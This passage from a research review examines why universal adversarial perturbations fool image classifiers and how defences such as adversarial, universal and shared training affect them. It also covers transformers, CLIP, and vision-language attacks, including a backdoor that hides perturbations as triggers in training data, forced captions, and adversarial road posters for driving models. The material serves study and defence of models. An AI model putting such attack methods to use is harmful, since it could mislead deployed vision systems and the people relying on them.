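Most of the evidence comes from already trained networks, where curvature, features and frequencies occur together. Changing the network could help to separate them. If shared curvature is the cause, flattening the decision boundary in the shared directions should make universal perturbations fail. If networks classify using the directions in which they are vulnerable, as Jetley and colleagues argue, any successful defence should lower accuracy on clean images. If the cause is sensitivity to fine detail, the perturbations that still work after a defence should be coarser.

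### Training on a fixed set of perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, then trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to about half of the images. For each of these images, they scaled the perturbation to the smallest multiple that fooled the network. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. The error rate on clean images rose slightly. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

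The network evidently has far more than ten weaknesses, which is consistent with all three accounts. Ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so most of a curved subspace with a hundred dimensions would remain. An attacker could also use the features of other classes, or stripes of a different width. If the frequency account is right, the new perturbations should differ from the old ones in texture as well as position. A convolutional network treats shifted patterns much alike, so learning to ignore a texture in one position should also protect it against shifted copies. One could test this prediction by comparing the spectra of the old and new perturbations.

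### Penalising curvature

A version of the curvature analysis, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), concludes that a robust classifier must suppress the shared positively curved directions, possibly through a penalty during training. It leaves testing this to future work.

The nearest thing to that experiment comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They added this penalty to the training loss ℓ:

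‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient and h is a short step. The penalty is large when the gradient changes quickly as the image moves in the direction that most raises the loss. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with the penalty on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classified 36.3% of images correctly under a per-image attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, up from 0.0%. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2%, and adversarial training lowered it to 79.4%. On a larger network, an attack that uses no gradients did no better than the gradient-based one, so the penalty had not merely hidden the gradients.

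Flattening a network therefore helps against per-image attacks but makes the network much less accurate. But the group did not test universal perturbations, and the penalty targets a different kind of curvature from the one in the theorem. It reduces the curvature of the loss along a direction that leads towards the boundary, whereas the theorem requires the boundary itself to curve in sideways directions that many images share. Even a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, has a loss that curves along the gradient.

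The group's measurements look much like this. The average absolute cosine between the gradient and the loss's most curved direction was 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. For a linear classifier it would be 1. The overall size of the Hessian also fell during training with the penalty, so sideways curvature probably fell too. A direct test would penalise curvature only in the shared subspace and then compute a new universal perturbation.

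*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) penalises steep slopes instead of curvature. It derives upper bounds on the effectiveness of universal perturbations from the size of the network's Jacobians, and reports that the penalty makes networks up to four times as robust to these perturbations while maintaining accuracy on clean inputs. This result fits the explanations based on shared normals and sensitive layers, and counts against the idea that robustness to universal perturbations must reduce accuracy. It doesn't rule out curvature as a cause, because gentler slopes can also move the boundary further away in every direction, not just along the normal.

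### Adversarial training changes everything at once

Standard adversarial training computes a new perturbation for each training image. Any universal perturbation is also a possible per-image perturbation, so a network that withstands every per-image perturbation up to a given size also withstands every universal one up to that size.

In practice, adversarial training protects well against universal perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues tested a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under universal attack from 9.2% to 86.1%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The universal perturbation thus reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

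All three accounts predict that adversarial training improves robustness to universal perturbations, but it changes too many things at once to favour one of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it greatly reduces the curvature of the loss and also moves the boundary further from the images. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found that adversarially trained ResNet-50s are less sensitive to texture and rely more on low frequencies. The greater distance alone might explain the improvement. If training simply magnified the region around each image by a factor of two, a universal perturbation would have to be twice as long.

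Other interventions are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Democratic Training also stopped attacks that left the entropy unchanged, and lowering the resolution removes image detail along with the perturbation.

### Training against shared perturbations

Universal adversarial training changes the network more selectively. Shafahi and colleagues use a single perturbation throughout training. At each step, they update the weights to lower the average loss on perturbed images, then update the perturbation to raise that loss.

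Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-wise Perturbations*, found that a single perturbation affects some classes more than others. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy for every class except "bird". A dominant label would explain this, since a perturbation that makes the network classify images as "bird" does not reduce its accuracy on birds. Benz, Zhang and colleagues therefore use a separate perturbation for each true class during training. An attacker could not use these perturbations, because the true class is unknown during an attack, but they expose the network to more varied patterns.

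The table gives accuracies from their CIFAR-10 comparison, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, universal attack | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 20.9% | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| Per-image adversarial | 83.8% | 82.6% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.7% | 88.5% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Class-wise universal | 93.6% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

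Benz and colleagues call per-image adversarial training the least robust of the three defences, and networks trained this way do have the lowest accuracy under attack. But the attack lowers their accuracy by only about one point, compared with about five after universal training. Their scores are low almost entirely because the training reduces their accuracy on clean images.

Class-wise training nearly removes the vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and lowers clean accuracy by about one point, much less than Jetley and colleagues' account would suggest. The loss is larger on harder tasks. Class-wise training lowered the wide ResNet's clean accuracy by 4.8 points on CIFAR-100. Universal training lowered the clean accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' AlexNet by 6.9 points on ImageNet, while raising its accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%. Even where the loss is small, the network may still use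 its old directions but respond only when a pattern is strong, like the neurons with thresholds in the example of a hundred clusters.

Networks trained against universal perturbations remain easy to fool one image at a time. Under a strong per-image attack, Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classified only 17.2% or 2.6% of images correctly, depending on how training had updated the perturbation. Yet the network that scored 2.6% classified 91.6% correctly under universal attack. Nearly every image still has a small perturbation that fools the network, but the universal attack no longer finds one that works for many images. Useless gradients cannot explain that failure, since the per-image attack relies on gradients and succeeds. This is the best evidence that universality has a cause beyond whatever puts a decision boundary near each image. It leaves open whether the images had shared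 normals, curved directions or textures before the training.

### Between one image and all of them

In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen split each training batch into groups of s images and compute one perturbation per group. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training, and a larger s is closer to universal training, so s plays the same role as K in Park and colleagues' experiments. Merging groups cannot raise the worst-case loss, because an attacker with two separate perturbations could always make them equal. Training with any s therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss under universal attack, and larger groups give a tighter bound.

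Robustness was measured by searching for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which a universal perturbation makes the network wrong on 75% of images. The table compares networks with similar clean accuracy. The perturbations were shared across 64 images on CIFAR-10 and 32 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, budget needed | ImageNet subset, clean accuracy | ImageNet subset, budget needed |
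|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| Per-image adversarial | 91.6% | 31.6 | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| Shared adversarial | 91.6% | 38.1 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

Shared adversarial training improves robustness, though on the ImageNet subset its advantage over ordinary adversarial training is small. With a milder setting, it raised the perturbation budget needed to fool the model on that subset from 8.4 to 14.9, while clean accuracy barely fell, to 77.4%, so some of the vulnerability is evidently unnecessary for classification.

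A street-scene experiment separates the two kinds of robustness more clearly. The group defended a Cityscapes segmentation network in two ways, choosing settings that gave about the same performance on clean images. The attacker had to make the network's output match one fixed label map on 95% of pixels.

| Training | Budget needed, per-image attack | Budget needed, universal attack |
|---|---|---|
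| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Per-image adversarial | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Per-image training raised both budgets by a factor of three or four, much as if it had moved the boundary outwards in all directions. Shared training roughly doubled the per-image budget but multiplied the universal one by more than five. Mummadi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack can do. A per-image perturbation can weaken the edges of a particular building as well as draw new ones, while a universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it can only add structure. Shared training would then teach the network mainly to ignore added structure.

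That supports the view of universal perturbations as features added to the image, but the comparison has weaknesses. The training budgets differed greatly (8 for per-image training, 30 for shared training), the figures are upper bounds from a search, and the universal attacks used only 16 test images.

### What survives the defences

The perturbations that still work are larger and mostly easy to see. On a photograph, a perturbation with a budget of 25.6 out of 255 is plainly visible, and at 111.7 the added street scene dominates the original. For CIFAR-10 networks with the strongest shared training, the perturbation hides a cat so well that a person couldn't recognise it either, and an error on such an image is hardly a fault in the network.

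Many of the perturbations that still fool hardened networks are also coarser, as the frequency account predicts. Mummadi and colleagues describe smoother patterns after strong shared training, and object-like ones on CIFAR-10. Benz and colleagues saw repeating textures give way to locally smooth patches. But on the ImageNet subset, the perturbations that survived ordinary adversarial training still looked like high-frequency noise, and those for Shafahi and colleagues' hardened AlexNet had little geometric structure. These are judgements by eye. The size of the perturbation also matters, because a large one can compete with the photograph at low frequencies whether or not the network has changed. Comparing the spectra of perturbations of equal size would remove this effect.

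Adversarial training mostly removes the dominant label. On the ImageNet subset, an untargeted universal perturbation made the ordinary network predict the same wrong class almost every time. After either kind of adversarial training, the wrong answers were spread over many more classes, even though the perturbations were stronger. If the perturbation's features simply outweighed the photograph's, a stronger perturbation should produce a single label more often. The stronger perturbations may instead work partly by covering up image content the network needs. Mummadi and colleagues therefore call for Jetley and colleagues' result to be tested again on defended networks. In Park and colleagues' scaling test, an adversarially trained network did not respond to an ordinary network's pattern at any strength, which also suggests that the defended network responds to different features.

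### Vision transformers

All these training experiments used convolutional networks. The main evidence on shared curvature, class-associated directions, spatial frequency and recognisable patches also comes from older convolutional networks. The theory of training bias rests mostly on small fully connected ones. In their 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who include an author of the curvature analysis, still called for more research on the geometry of other architectures.

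The explanations based on shared sensitive directions and on dominant features both have some support on transformers. Kuvshinova and colleagues' dense singular vectors, which exploit shared sensitive directions, had a moderate effect on DeiT and ViT. The FG-UAP results for DeiT fit the dominant-feature explanation.

The curvature theorem does not depend on the architecture, so it would apply to a transformer whose decision boundary bends in the same directions near most images. The frequency account depends much more on convolution, and *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata* (2020) takes it furthest. The paper starts from Khrulkov and Oseledets' iteration, which repeatedly multiplies by the Jacobians of many images, and replaces those Jacobians with one small convolution. The resulting cellular automaton, a simple grid in which each cell repeatedly updates from its neighbours,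 produces universal perturbations without a loss in fooling rate. These perturbations resemble Turing patterns, the spots and stripes that mathematical biologists use to model animal coats. The paper infers that the network's non-linear steps average out over many images, leaving a process that is the same everywhere in the picture.

A vision transformer divides the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and applies the same linear map to each one. Shifting a pattern by 16 pixels moves the same patch contents to new positions, but shifting it by three pixels changes the contents of every patch. If the frequency account also holds for transformers, their universal perturbations should lose less of their effect when shifted by whole patches than when shifted by other distances.

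Visible stickers that replace part of the image provide some related evidence. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, notes that earlier attacks of this kind had to line up exactly with the transformer's grid. Shao trains a generator network to produce a sticker that works at any position, so dependence on the grid comes partly from how the attacker optimises. It would be easy to test whether faint perturbations also work when shifted.

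Attackers have begun to target the attention mechanism. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) mentions such attacks, along with studies that found limits to convolution-based universal perturbations on transformers. The success of such an attack would not by itself show that attention is why ordinary universal perturbations work.

### Models without a fixed list of classes

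CLIP turns an image into a vector φ(x), its embedding, and does the same with text. To classify, a user supplies one text per class, with embeddings t₁, t₂ and so on. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) gives the rule, in which τ is a constant:

P(c | x) = exp(cos(t_c, φ(x))/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(tₖ, φ(x))/τ)

If the text vectors have length 1, the boundary between classes c and k consists of the images for which

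(t_c − tₖ) · φ(x) = 0

This boundary is flat in the embedding space, so any curvature in pixel space comes from the image encoder φ. The user can add or remove classes without changing the model. Boundary curvature is therefore well defined for CLIP once someone has chosen the texts, but it depends on those texts as well as the model.

The same goes for a dominant label, since deleting its text would send the images elsewhere. But the idea of dominance can do without labels. It becomes

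φ(x + v) ≈ φ(v)

so all perturbed images have nearly the same embedding. A weaker possibility is that the perturbation shifts every embedding by a common vector u:

φ(x + v) ≈ φ(x) + u

If a perturbation shifts the features of all images in the same way, the images stay as different from one another as before, and their new labels can vary. *CBV* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It hides a universal perturbation in training images as a trigger for later misuse because such perturbations are thought to move the features of different images consistently. One could check this by computing the feature change φ(x + v) − φ(x) for many images and comparing the directions.

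*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) optimises a visible universal patch for infrared pictures of people. The patch is meant to move CLIP's features away from the correct category without imitating any other object. In the paper's examples, CLIP's top label changes from "person" to "zebra", "giraffe", "elephant" or "frisbee", depending on the picture. This looks more like a shift away from "person" than the effect of one dominant feature. However, there are only a handful of examples, and a visible patch also hides part of the image.

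Many attacks on image-text models have goals other than changing a label. The attack in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, is designed to make a model match images with the wrong texts. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024) shows that its perturbation substantially changes heat maps of the image regions that influence the output. Any successful attack would probably cause such a change, so it does little to explain why the perturbation works.

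The concepts are harder to apply to models that write free text. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) altered 7 of the 577 patches that a captioning model receives, in the same way for every image, and obtained a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. One output can therefore dominate even without a list of labels. Curvature is harder to transfer. The model writes one word at a time, and choosing each word from its vocabulary is a classification, so there is a boundary at every step. But crossing it may only replace a word with a synonym. The boundary matters when the researcher has picked two outputs with different consequences, such as "brake" and "accelerate".

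Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, studied outputs of that kind from three models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They placed adversarial posters beside the road in a driving simulator. Posters optimised for one model kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness on another. Transfer was stronger between the two models that the researchers class as having CLIP-based encoders, which suggests that the shared weakness lies in the encoder. Three models are too few to be sure, since they also differ in their language models and in how they connect the two parts. Testing one encoder with several language models, and one language model with several encoders, would settle the question.
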